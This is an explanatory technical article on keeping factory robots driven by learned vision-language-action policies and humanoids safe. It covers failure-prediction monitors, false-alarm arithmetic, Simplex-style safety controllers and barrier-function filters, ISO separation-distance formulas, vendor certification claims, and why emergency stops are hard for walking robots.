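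FIPER's other measure is the entropy of a batch of action chunks. Entropy is low when the chunks fall into a few clear groups, such as reaching for the left cup or the right cup, and high when they scatter. FIPER raises an alarm only when both measures, each summed over a short period, exceed their conformal thresholds. It needs no recordings of failures. Römer and colleagues report that it predicted failures earlier and more accurately than existing methods in five simulated and real environments.

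If each measure has a false-alarm rate of 5%, requiring both, as FIPER does, keeps the combined rate at 5% or less, whereas stopping on either one, as Sentinel does, could raise it to 10%. But requiring both also misses more failures. For example, a policy that consistently reaches for the spot where an object used to be has low entropy, so FIPER would probably not raise an alarm.

### Will this run fail?

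Many unfamiliar situations are harmless. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) ran OpenVLA on ten simulated tasks with the same seven kinds of change as *LIBERO-Plus*. OpenVLA still succeeded in 751 of the 1,400 changed runs. Their monitor therefore first estimates whether the input is unfamiliar and then, as the run proceeds, whether the run will fail.

Both results are ROC-AUC scores. Here, ROC-AUC is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The measure does not depend on the threshold for raising an alarm, so a high value doesn't show how many false alarms a factory would get.

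VLA-Scope scored 0.945 at detecting unfamiliar input, but it was trained on examples of all seven kinds of change. A simpler detector trained only on unchanged scenes scored 0.818. VLA-Scope flagged every changed camera but only 61% of changed object layouts. It checks once, before the robot moves, so it would not detect a lamp that fails halfway through the run.

Predicting failure was harder. The ROC-AUC was 0.685 after 10 actions, 0.768 after 30 and 0.850 after 60. The median successful run took between 90 and 120 actions, so it was at least half over by the time the ROC-AUC reached 0.850.

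The alarm counts are less encouraging than the ROC-AUC. At the 60th action, the monitor rated 70.7% of the eventual failures and 12.5% of the eventual successes as likely to fail. But by then it had raised at least one alarm in 83.5% of the failures and 50.7% of the successes, so a robot that stops at the first alarm would have interrupted half of its successful runs.

The monitor in *SAFE* (2025) is a small network that reads only the features from the VLA's last layer and outputs a failure score. Its developers had found that features from failing runs resemble each other even when the tasks differ, so they trained the network on successful and failed runs of several tasks and tested it on others. On new tasks in simulation, the better of two versions had an average ROC-AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative.

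SAFE adds less than a millisecond to each decision. Monitors that compare batches of chunks add more delay, since generating ten chunks instead of one made π0 about 1.5 times slower. But SAFE needs recordings of failures. For the tests on a real arm, its developers collected 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks. Collecting failures this way would be unwise with a robot that can break things when it fails.

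### Checking before the robot moves

Some systems check a robot's planned movements before it carries them out. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a VLA that writes down its next step, such as picking up the soup, before it acts. Even when the written step is right, the robot may do something else, such as grasp the cream cheese. The paper's method, SEAL, has the VLA generate ten candidate action sequences and simulates the outcome of each. GPT-4o then judges whether the outcome matches the written step, and the robot carries out the first candidate that passes.

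SEAL succeeded in 94% to 97% of ordinary simulated runs. With a changed viewpoint and background, it succeeded in only 45%, which was still the best result of the four methods tested. SEAL can only choose from ten candidates, and all of them may be bad.

The method would be harder to use in a factory. Wu and colleagues ran their tests in a simulator and used copies of it to predict the outcomes. A real robot would need a digital model of its surroundings or a video model, and both make mistakes. GPT-4o also saw only the run's first image and the predicted final image, so it would miss a collision in between that left no visible trace.

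A planner can ask a person for help when it is unsure which step to take. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) describes KnowNo, a method that uses conformal prediction to remove implausible options from a set of possible next steps. The robot carries out the remaining step if there is only one and asks for help if there are several. For example, a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls should ask which one, because the wrong bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire.

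To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an engineer collects 99 scenes in which the right next step is known. The planner's confidence in the right step is at least 0.10 in 95 of them, so the robot keeps every step that meets this threshold. In a new scene, the planner gives 0.55 to the first bowl, 0.40 to the second and 0.05 to closing the door. Both bowls remain, so the robot asks which one to use. In new scenes from the same distribution as the original 99, the remaining steps will include the right one at least 95% of the time.

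KnowNo detects ambiguity rather than danger, so it would not help if the planner rated only one place as plausible for a can of solvent and that place was the shelf beside the curing oven.

### Most alarms may be false

Researchers often test monitors on roughly equal numbers of failed and successful runs. Failures are much rarer on a production line that works well, so false alarms can outnumber real ones. The same can happen with a model that advises plant operators.

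Suppose that 1% of runs fail, and that a monitor catches 90% of failures and gives false alarms in 5% of successful runs. In 10,000 runs, 100 fail and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also raises an alarm in 495 of the 9,900 successful runs. The share of alarms that are real is

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 90/585 ≈ 15%

The same monitor gives very different results with other policies:

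| Runs that fail | Alarms in 10,000 runs | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,200 | 1,800 | 82% |
| 5% | 925 | 450 | 49% |
| 1% | 585 | 90 | 15% |
| 0.1% | about 509 | 9 | 1.8% |

As the policy improves, a larger share of the monitor's alarms are false unless the monitor improves too. With one run a minute and 1% of runs failing, the monitor would raise about 28 alarms in an eight-hour shift, and only about four would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% while the monitor still caught 90% of failures. A conformal guarantee of that rate requires at least 109 successful calibration runs, and the higher alarm threshold would normally cause the monitor to miss more failures.

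### Responding to an alarm

The robot can stop, back up or ask for help. The best choice depends partly on how much disruption a false alarm causes. If the arm slows down for five seconds each time, 24 false alarms take up two minutes of a shift. If each one brings a worker over for two minutes, they take up 48 minutes, and the worker may have to step within the arm's reach every time. A sensible compromise would be to slow down at the first alarm and stop only if the alarm persists, since many of VLA-Scope's alarms in successful runs were temporary.

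Stopping and backing up can themselves cause damage. An arm that freezes while pressing on a part may keep pressing, and one that reverses with its gripper caught on a cable will pull the cable along. A humanoid can fall over when it stops, so some monitors predict whether it can still stop safely. A safety filter instead blocks individual movements that would break a stated limit, whether or not the task is about to fail.

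An alarm has to come early enough for a response to prevent harm. Most published detection times count from the start of the run, so they don't show how much warning a person would get. Sentinel's alarms on the real chair task, for example, came an average of 9.6 seconds after the start. Agia and colleagues say that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them, and Agia (2026) repeats this in the dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*. SAFE's developers marked by hand when each failed run went wrong, and they conclude that their monitor can potentially raise an alarm before then. In their examples from the real arm, however, the alarm came after the object had slipped or the policy had frozen.

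These monitors also check for task failure rather than harm. If the calibration data include successful runs in which the robot bumped a worker's hand, the monitor will treat such runs as normal.

Sentinel and SAFE were tested in simulation and on research robots, and VLA-Scope and SEAL only in simulation, so the results don't show how these monitors would perform over months on a production line. A factory could find out by recording a monitor's alarms without acting on them. If 1% of runs fail, collecting 100 failures takes about 10,000 runs, or 21 eight-hour shifts at one run a minute. If the monitor caught 90 of the 100, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 95%.

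## Can a certified safety system contain an uncertified model?

A monitor that catches nine failures in ten is far too unreliable to protect people on its own. Engineers usually propose instead that the learned model perform the task while a separate, simple, certified system enforces the limits. This works well when a person walks up to a robot arm, because a sensor can measure the distance and stopping the arm removes most of the danger. The arrangement is less effective against dangers that the sensors don't measure.

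In the Simplex architecture, which predates today's robot models, a high-performance controller without a safety guarantee normally runs the machine. A monitor switches control to a simpler, safe controller when danger is near. Engineers originally proposed the architecture to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

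In a robot cell, the VLA would be the high-performance controller. The safe controller wouldn't need to be able to pack a box and might only brake the arm. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this asymmetry as fundamental to Simplex, because a controller that only has to maintain or restore safety is much easier to verify than one that does the task.

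The monitor has to switch to the safe controller early enough to prevent an accident. Suppose an arm moves towards a press at 1 metre per second, the system takes 0.15 seconds to react, and the arm brakes at 2.5 m/s². The arm travels 15 centimetres before it starts to brake and another 20 while braking, so the monitor must switch at least 35 centimetres from the press.

For more complicated machines, engineers must prove which states the safe controller can recover from. If they can prove this only for a small region, the monitor must take over early, and the learned controller can operate only in a narrow range of states. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) enlarge this region for mobile robots by switching among several safe controllers as conditions change. Their system stayed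 safe when they introduced faults and when a controller trained by imitation was steering.

### Stopping, slowing down and limiting force

Factories already protect people from conventional robots in a similar way. The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was updated in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and part 2 covers the finished application, including the gripper and the surroundings. According to the machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions, part 2 now contains the rules for people and robots that share a space, which used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066.

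With a monitored stop, the robot halts before a person enters its area. The motors may stay powered, but a safety controller checks that the arm is still and cuts the power if it moves. Speed and separation monitoring lets the robot keep working as a person approaches, but slows it as the distance shrinks and stops it before they can touch. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps the force low enough to prevent injury. The standard also covers hand guiding, in which a person steers the arm directly.

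The first three protections do not depend on the policy's output, so a factory can in principle keep them and replace a fixed program with a VLA. The engineer must then allow for movements that the old program never made. If that program never swung the arm towards the aisle at full speed, the arm's stopping distance in that direction hardly mattered. A VLA might make that movement at any time, so the stopping-distance calculation has to cover the fastest movement that the safety controller permits.

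### How far away must the sensor be?

A light curtain or scanner has to detect a person early enough for the machine to stop before they reach it. The traditional formula for the minimum distance comes from another standard, ISO 13855:

*S* = *KT* + *C*

Here *K* is the person's speed, *T* is the time from detection until the machine has stopped, and *C* allows for how far somebody can reach before the sensor detects them. For a walking speed of 1,600 mm/s, a stopping time of 0.5 seconds and an allowance of 128 mm:

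*S* = 1,600 × 0.5 + 128 = 928 mm

This is the formula from the 2010 edition, which ISO (2024) has withdrawn and replaced. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the current version:

*S* = (*K* × *T*) + *D*<sub>DS</sub> + *Z*

According to the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation, *D*<sub>DS</sub> is the new name for *C*, and engineers now calculate it from how far somebody could reach over, through or under the detection field. *Z* covers uncertainties such as measurement error and weakening brakes. If *D*<sub>DS</sub> is still 128 mm and *Z* is zero, the answer remains 928 mm. A *Z* of 50 mm would raise it to 978 mm.

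The standard also sets a speed of 2,000 mm/s for a reaching hand, which would give a distance of 1,128 mm in this example. Since that exceeds 500 mm, the engineer may use 1,600 mm/s instead. A person running at 3,000 mm/s would cover 1.5 metres in the half second the machine takes to stop, so even a correctly calculated distance does not protect everyone.

*T* includes the braking time but excludes the time a VLA needs for a prediction, since the stop signal bypasses the policy. If the policy can move a heavier load or reach a higher speed than the engineer measured, braking can take longer. An increase in *T* from 0.5 to 0.7 seconds means the sensor has to be placed 320 mm further away.

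The current edition also includes a term for hazards that move towards the person. Suppose a mobile robot travels at 1,000 mm/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and takes another 0.4 seconds to brake to a stop. It covers 100 mm before braking and 200 mm while braking, so the distance rises from 928 to 1,228 mm.

Speed and separation monitoring sets a robot's highest safe speed according to its distance from a person. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 m/s² and a minimum gap of 25 centimetres. With these values, the conventional formula lets the arm move towards a person at 1.4 m/s from two metres away and 0.56 m/s from one metre, and requires it to stop at 49 centimetres.

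### Control barrier functions

Stopping is a crude response if the robot only needs to slow down slightly or pass further to one side. A safety filter can instead make the smallest change to the policy's command that keeps the robot within its limits. Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula *h*(*x*) that gives the remaining safety margin when the robot is in state *x*. The safe set contains all states with *h*(*x*) ≥ 0. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

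d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

where *α* is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as it approaches zero.

Take a robot that moves straight towards a wall and must not cross a line 10 centimetres in front of it. Let *h* be the distance to the line and *u* the commanded speed towards it. The distance shrinks at speed *u*, so d*h*/d*t* = −*u* and the condition becomes *u* ≤ *αh*. With *α* = 2 per second, the filter has this effect:

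| Distance to the line | Policy's command | Command after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.05 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 0 | 0.8 m/s | 0 |

The robot never crosses the line, even if the policy keeps commanding full speed. The filter does not alter commands that move the robot away from the wall. For an arm moving in three dimensions, the filter solves a small optimisation problem in every control cycle to find the permitted command closest to the policy's.

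In the example, the robot changes speed instantly. A real arm needs time to brake, so *h* has to allow for the stopping distance. Parma and colleagues do this for speed and separation monitoring. Their function computes the smallest predicted distance between the arm and the person during an emergency stop, then subtracts the required minimum. The prediction is based on the person's measured speed and acceleration rather than an assumed steady approach.

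In a simulated run of 15,000 seconds, the arm completed only 41 laps of a pick-and-place path with a conventional module that slowed or stopped it. With one version of the new filter, it completed 994 laps but swerved so far around the person that it reached only 63% of the points on the path. With a second version, which could slow the arm along the path and limited how far it strayed, it completed 789 laps and reached 93% of the points.

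The new filter isn't ready to replace a certified function. In the real-world test, the predicted margin sometimes fell below zero while the arm was still moving towards the person, because the arm could not brake or reverse quickly enough. In 0.0004% of control cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second, the software also failed to find a solution in time, and the arm repeated its previous command. One repeated command lasts two milliseconds and does little harm, but an assessor would need to know how many could occur in a row.

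A safety layer can also sit on top of a robot foundation model. In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) tested this with Octo, an open model they trained to play air hockey on a real robot arm. Their layer converts each command into one that satisfies the constraints, such as keeping the tool on the table's surface and the arm clear of the table.

With the layer, Octo stayed within the constraints at every training stage tested. Without it, Octo severely violated them and scored less often, although it had learned from safe demonstrations. The violations grew as training continued.

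The layer depends on the robot's known state, a model of how commands change that state, and constraints that engineers write as smooth formulas. These requirements are fairly easy to meet for a flat table, but Tölle and colleagues acknowledge that writing all the constraints for a particular scene can be demanding.

### Filters for VLAs

A filter for a VLA usually has to find the obstacles as well as avoid them. AEGIS, which Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built for this purpose, works as follows:

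1. A language model that accepts images names the one object most likely to be in the way.
2. A detector finds that object in the camera image, and depth cameras measure its position and shape.
3. Software encloses the object in one ellipsoid and the gripper in another.
4. A control barrier function keeps the two ellipsoids apart.

Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, extended AEGIS to protect the wrist and forearm as well, and to follow an obstacle that moves. Both studies used π0.5 in simulation:

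| Test | Filter | Runs with a collision | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, fixed obstacles | None | 82.9% | 57.8% |
| Hu and colleagues, fixed obstacles | AEGIS | 31.1% | 67.5% |
| Agarwal, five moving conditions and one fixed | None | 65.6% | 62.9% |
| Agarwal, five moving conditions and one fixed | AEGIS | 35.7% | 62.6% |
| Agarwal, five moving conditions and one fixed | Agarwal's filter | 27.3% | 61.4% |

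The main result seems to be reproducible. When Agarwal tested AEGIS on Hu and colleagues' fixed obstacles, the robot collided in 30.8% of runs, almost exactly the original figure. The collision rates overstate the danger because they count any run in which the obstacle moved by more than 1 millimetre. Agarwal also measured how often the robot touched the obstacle, which fell from 53.9% of runs without a filter to 13.2% with the new filter.

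AEGIS raised task success overall, partly because π0.5 had been knocking over obstacles that then hid the objects needed for the task. But on long tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter can cause distribution shift, for example by pushing the arm unusually high above the table, and that the policy may then fail to recover.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle as long as the ellipsoids fully enclose both. They blame the remaining collisions mainly on the cameras and software that locate the obstacle, and partly on the unprotected arm. Agarwal's results suggest that better perception would help only a little. In one condition with a moving obstacle, the filter reduced collisions from 46.0% to 22.4%, and giving it the obstacle's exact shape and motion reduced them only to 18.4%.

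Some of the gap comes from the filter, which only approximates how each part of the arm will move and leaves the elbow and upper arm unprotected. It also carries out the policy's original command if no permitted command exists, whereas a certified safety function would stop the arm.

In tests on a real SO-101 arm, somebody carried a bottle or box across the arm's path. The arm touched the object in 3 of 16 runs with Agarwal's filter and 11 of 16 without. It completed the task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without.

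The filter in *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) adjusts a whole action chunk at once, and in a case study it steered a real robot around a fragile bottle. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) guides its filter with the VLA's attention, the weights the VLA assigns to different parts of an image. This makes the filter less independent, because if the VLA misses an obstacle, the filter may miss it too.

These filters could prevent a lot of broken glassware and might reduce how often a robot has to make a protective stop. They cannot replace the safeguards that protect people while contact still occurs in 13% of runs.

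### Certificates for an arm and a computer

Companies now sell certified equipment for robots that work without fences, but the certificates cover less than the advertising may suggest. Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) announces an arm that detects nearby objects and adjusts its speed. SGS Fimko, a Finnish subsidiary of the testing company SGS, certified the arm to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1. Mantis says all the arm's safety features reach PL d.

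The arm's top speed is 10 metres per second and its reach is 90 centimetres, so at full speed it could cross its whole reach in under a tenth of a second. It has to slow down well before anyone comes close. The certificate applies to the arm, not to a finished workstation. Part 1 of the standard treats a robot as partly completed machinery (ISO, 2025), so the installer still has to assess the gripper, the parts and the surroundings under part 2. Mantis advertises "Physical AI", but its announcement mentions no certificate for a learned policy's choice of movements.

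NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics is a collection of hardware and software for building safety systems, and its parts have different kinds of approval:

| Part | Status, according to NVIDIA |
|---|---|
| Safety island, an isolated processor inside the IGX Thor computer | "SIL 3 capable" |
| Halos Core, the operating system | Certified to automotive safety standards |
| Camera system for forklifts that load trailers | Safety concept inspected by TÜV Rheinland |
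| Other companies' products with a Halos certificate | Documents inspected by NVIDIA's own experts |

"Capable" means that engineers can use the processor in a SIL 3 safety function, not that every robot containing it has one. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* advises customers to check the certification documents for the exact configuration and scope. The US accreditation body ANAB has accredited NVIDIA's inspection laboratory, but NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI* describes the laboratory's reports as support for final certification by an outside agency. Agility, which makes humanoid robots, is using the laboratory this way.

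The trailer-loading concept also departs from the Simplex idea, because it relies on a neural network to decide when protection can be switched off. A forklift's own sensors often mistake trailer walls and cargo for obstacles, which makes it move very slowly. NVIDIA therefore adds cameras around the loading area. When the cameras show that the area is clear of people and the forklift is inside the trailer, the system mutes the forklift's own safety sensors. It turns them back on when a person enters, or when a monitor detects a blocked camera or poor lighting.

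In a Simplex system, the learned controller can make any mistake without disabling the protection. Here, the protection stays off if the network fails to detect a person. The monitor helps with unfamiliar images, but the network can also miss someone in an ordinary image, so the PL and SIL bands apply to the rate at which the network misses people.

### Filters depend on their sensors

A safety filter can do its calculations perfectly and still permit a collision if its sensors supply the wrong distance. Barak Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives the example of a warehouse robot travelling at 1.2 m/s. It reacts in 0.25 seconds, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and keeps a margin of 0.2 metres, so the clear distance it needs is

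1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2² / (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 m

If a pallet blocks the view and the robot can be sure of only 0.8 metres of clear space, it must slow down or stop. But if an outdated map still shows two clear metres, the filter will let it continue. The arithmetic holds even though Or heads STATE16, a company with an interest in this field.

Certified sensors stop the machine when a self-test fails, whereas most VLA filters rely on ordinary cameras. Agarwal found that collisions rose from 22.4% to 30.3% when the obstacle moved but the filter kept using its original position. In 6 of 624 runs, the language model also named the wrong object, so the filter treated a harmless object as the obstacle.

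Parma and colleagues report that a 2022 technical specification for vision-based protective devices has led to certified systems that track people in real time. Their own group used a camera with a radar sensor as a second check on the person's position.

### The cost of frequent stops

A cautious safety system can make a robot too slow to be worth using, as the conventional module's 41 laps show. A station that people pass 30 times an hour would lose ten minutes of every hour if each stop took 20 seconds. A filter avoids many full stops but may keep the robot from finishing its task. In Agarwal's tests with fixed obstacles, the share of runs that avoided the obstacle but failed the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9% when the filter protected the whole lower arm.

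Such losses give a factory a reason to shrink the protected area or mute its sensors. Moving the walkway or adding a partial fence is usually better, because it reduces stops without weakening the protection.

### Hot liquids, sharp tools and loose loads

Limits on speed, force and distance protect people from the robot's movement, but sometimes the main danger is what the robot carries. A robot moving at walking pace can still pour hot oil over someone's hand. ISO 10218-2 does not cover hazards from loads such as molten metal or acid, and ISO 13855 excludes ejected material, heat, fumes and falling parts. A factory that complies with both standards may still have to deal with these dangers separately.

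A force limit also depends on the shape of the object that touches the person. A force of 100 newtons spread over one square centimetre produces a pressure of 1 megapascal. On a blade edge 20 millimetres long and 0.1 millimetres wide, the same force produces 50 megapascals. An arm that is safe beside people with an empty gripper may therefore need a fence when it holds a knife. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 accordingly uses the term "collaborative applications" instead of "collaborative robots", as the automation company IDEC notes.

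A badly held load can leave the protected area. A part that slips out of the gripper at 2 metres per second, one metre above the floor, lands about 90 centimetres further on. The protective stop may itself cause the slip, since braking at 10 m/s² pulls a 5-kilogram part forwards with 50 newtons. Slips are harder to rule out with a learned policy because the grasp varies from one cycle to the next.

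Engineers can handle many of these cases with simple physical measures, such as lids on containers, guards on blades, side panels and a sensor that checks the grip before the arm speeds up. These measures would not help with the can of solvent beside the oven, which is dangerous even when the robot has stopped. Stopping is also the wrong response for a machine that falls over when it loses power.

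## Why is an emergency stop not enough for a humanoid robot?

An emergency stop makes most machines safe by cutting power to their motors, but a walking robot needs its motors to stay upright. Its safe state is usually a balanced stand, which requires working power, sensors and balancing software.

The standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises for users of its robot arms. On a walking robot, they would have these effects:

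| Category | How the machine stops | Effect on a walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off immediately | It falls |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then power goes off | It stops, then falls unless it has reached a position that needs no power, such as kneeling |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and power stays on | It stands for as long as its control system works |

Engineers must not use Category 2, which looks the most suitable, to stop a machine when there is danger, according to *Stop Category*, a guide by the sensor maker wenglor. Categories 0 and 1 both end with the power off. Even the monitored stop used with robot arms cuts the power if the arm moves.

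### A humanoid in a Siemens cell

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, examined how much of a conventional safety system still works with a humanoid. The team, from Siemens, put a Unitree G1 in a cell of about 3 by 1.5 metres, where it picked up a one-inch cube, carried it and put it down. A conveyor enclosed most of the cell, and a light curtain guarded the open side. A stop has three stages:

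1. **Detection:** Somebody crosses the light curtain or presses the emergency stop button, and a fail-safe input module registers the signal.
2. **Evaluation:** A fail-safe PLC, which has built-in checks for its own faults, issues a stop command.
3. **Reaction:** The command travels over a wireless link to a program on the robot's own computer, which tells the walking policy to stop. The robot comes to a balanced stand and stays there until somebody resets the system.

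The wireless link uses PROFIsafe, a protocol that numbers each message, checks it for errors and starts a timer. If no valid message arrives before the timer runs out, the robot stops.

Engineers can assess the first two stages and the wireless protocol with established methods. To show what is missing after that, Ding and colleagues compare their cell with a Siemens example of an ordinary emergency stop. The example's PFH is 0.91 × 10⁻⁹ for detection, 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ for evaluation and 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ for reaction, which adds up to about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹, far below the upper limit for PL e. These figures apply to the example's components, and the team has not yet calculated the PFH of its own cell.

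In the example, the reaction stage consists of two contactors, heavy switches that cut the motor power. In the humanoid cell, the G1's balancing policy replaces them. Nobody has established how often that policy fails dangerously, so the whole chain has no PFH. The robot's computer is not safety-rated either. It runs both the balancing policy and the program that receives the stop command, so a single crash could disable both.

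Ding and colleagues therefore do not claim PL e or SIL 3 for the complete system. They tentatively compare their stop to a category 1 stop, but have not established whether or when the robot's power turns off. If the power stays on, the stop fits the definition of category 2.

### How long the robot takes to stop

Most of the response time comes from the part of the chain that engineers cannot yet certify:

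| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain | 11 ms |
| Input module | 4–10 ms |
| Safety PLC | 15–40 ms |
| Wireless link | 30–39 ms normally, up to 192 ms before the timer runs out |
| Reception on the robot | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a stand | 300–1,000 ms |

Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, but the longest times add up to that only if the wireless delay is its normal 39 milliseconds. With the longest delay, 192 milliseconds, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds, which is the safer figure for deciding where to put the light curtain.

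The longer stopping time roughly doubles the distance that people must keep. With the 128 mm allowance used earlier, the distance formula gives 928 mm between the curtain and the hazard for a machine that stops in half a second, 1,888 mm for one that stops in 1.1 seconds, and about 2.2 metres for one that stops in 1.27 seconds. The last distance is more than the shorter side of the Siemens cell. A robot walking towards the curtain at half a metre per second could cover up to another 55 centimetres in 1.1 seconds, and would reach further still if it then fell forwards.

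The team also tested communication failures by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging the wired connection behind it and stopping the safety PLC, three times each. The G1 came to a balanced stand within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time and never fell. This result is useful because an earlier version of Agility's humanoid, Digit, would fall when it had trouble communicating with its external safety controller, according to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*. But with only twelve trials, the true rate of falls could still be as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence.

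The test plan also included people crossing the curtain while the robot walked, picked up the cube or put it down. Ding and colleagues report only the timings from those trials. They leave several other measurements for a later study, including how the stopping distance changes with speed, how often the system stops for no reason and how many lost wireless messages it tolerates.

### Why a hard stop can cause a fall

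If a walking robot suddenly stops its feet, its upper body keeps moving and can tip it over. To stop without falling, the robot has to put a foot far enough ahead to catch its weight. In a simple model that treats the robot as a weight on a light leg, that distance is

*d* = *v*√(*h*/*g*)

where *v* is the walking speed, *h* the height of the centre of mass and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. With the centre of mass 70 centimetres above the floor, a robot walking at 0.3 m/s needs support 8 centimetres ahead, which its front foot may already provide. At 1 m/s it needs support 27 centimetres ahead and will probably have to take another step.

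A stop command that arrives mid-step takes longer to carry out. With both feet on the ground, the robot has a wide base and can slow down quickly. With one foot in the air, it generally has to finish the step first. Since a person may cross the light curtain at any moment, engineers have to base the curtain's distance from the robot on the slowest mid-step stop.

A faster stop is nearly always safer for an ordinary machine, but a humanoid can fall on someone if it brakes too hard. Harder braking shortens the distance it travels towards a person, but past a certain point makes a fall onto them more likely. Ding and colleagues suggest limiting its walking speed to speeds at which it can recover its balance, and using physical protection against falls if the balancing policy fails.

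### Predicting whether the robot can stop

A runtime monitor can estimate whether the robot could still stop safely from its current state. If the chance gets too low, the robot stops before it reaches a state from which it can't. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained such a monitor for a G1 that took objects from a conveyor and carried them away:

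1. They recorded the robot's states during the task.
2. A simulator started from each of these states, ran the stopping policy and recorded whether the robot reached a stable stand without a fall or collision.
3. A neural network learned to predict the result.
4. They collected more examples of the kinds of state that the network often misjudged, and retrained it.

Trained on about 7,300 examples, the monitor detected 87.9% of unsafe states, compared with 78.3% for one trained on a similar number of evenly spaced examples. Its performance depended heavily on the alarm threshold. At one setting, it classified about 94% of both safe and unsafe states correctly. At the most cautious setting, it detected 99.4% of unsafe states but also misclassified 38% of safe ones, so the robot would often stop unnecessarily.

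In the test on a real G1, the monitor recognised 94.1% of unsafe states and 70% of safe ones. The states came from the real robot, but a simulator determined whether a stop from each would have succeeded. In this task, most unsafe stops involved the upper body hitting something while the legs stayed still, so the results are limited evidence of how well the monitor predicts falls. When the researchers increased the simulated floor's friction, stops began to tip the robot over the edges of its feet, and the monitor recognised only 74.7% of unsafe states, down from 88.8%.

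The SIL 2 band limits dangerous failures per hour, so accuracy above 99% is not enough to meet it, contrary to what Sun and colleagues argue. If a robot entered an unsafe state once an hour, a monitor that missed 0.6% of those states would fail about 6,000 times as often as SIL 2 allows. IEC 61508 does have another scale on which SIL 2 means success in more than 99% of cases, but it applies to functions needed no more than once a year. The later Siemens study, which shares three authors with Sun and colleagues' paper, concludes that such a monitor does not by itself provide the evidence for certification.

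### When the robot cannot stop safely

A newer system, from Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, also decides what the robot should do if it probably can't stop upright. One network estimates the probability of a successful stop. Another estimates a danger value *V* from the robot's movement and posture:

*V*<sub>now</sub> = max(*g*, min(*l*, *V*<sub>next</sub>))

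*g* is positive if the robot's body is too low or tilted too far, and *l* is positive while the robot is still moving. *V* is therefore negative only if the robot can come to rest before it falls. The robot tries to stand still only if both estimates have been favourable for five control steps in a row (a tenth of a second). Otherwise its motors go into damping mode, in which they resist movement and slow the fall.

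In simulation, the stopping policy succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states taken from recordings of human movement, but it was much less reliable at speeds of 2 to 3 metres per second. In a separate test with movements like those in training, 797 of 16,161 attempted stops failed. The system had wrongly approved only 31 of these, but it also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded. Following the system's predictions would therefore have caused about 2,290 falls, nearly all of them damped, compared with 797 if the robot had always tried to stay standing. That is an improvement only if a damped fall is much less dangerous than an undamped one, and Long and colleagues did not try to design the best way to fall.

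They also triggered stops on a real G1 near the riskiest moment of five recorded movements, with 30 attempts at each. The robot failed in 93% of attempts at the hardest movement and 50% at the second hardest, although the paper's list of counts gives only one failure in 30 for the latter. It failed in one to three of the 30 attempts at each of the other three movements. They had not recorded the robot's posture, so they inferred the failures from the two networks' estimates. This makes the trials weak evidence that those estimates are right.

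### Controlled collapse and wheels

Manufacturers are trying to prevent falls or make them less dangerous. The German company Neura Robotics has designed its 80-kilogram humanoid, 4NE1, to recover its balance after a fault such as a knee joint that stops responding. If it can't, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building, its founder told the Wall Street Journal (Mint). This should keep the robot from landing on someone a metre away, but a person touching it could still be hurt. If its centre of mass is 90 centimetres above the floor, a complete fall releases about 700 joules, as much as a 36-kilogram load dropped from two metres. The joints have to absorb much of that energy, even though a fault in one of them may have caused the fall.

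Agility has moved Digit's safety controller onto the robot and added a category 1 stop. The controller provides safety functions at PL d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. Agility did not consider these changes enough to protect people, and every Digit it has deployed works behind barriers. It intends its next model to work without barriers, at a safe distance from people.

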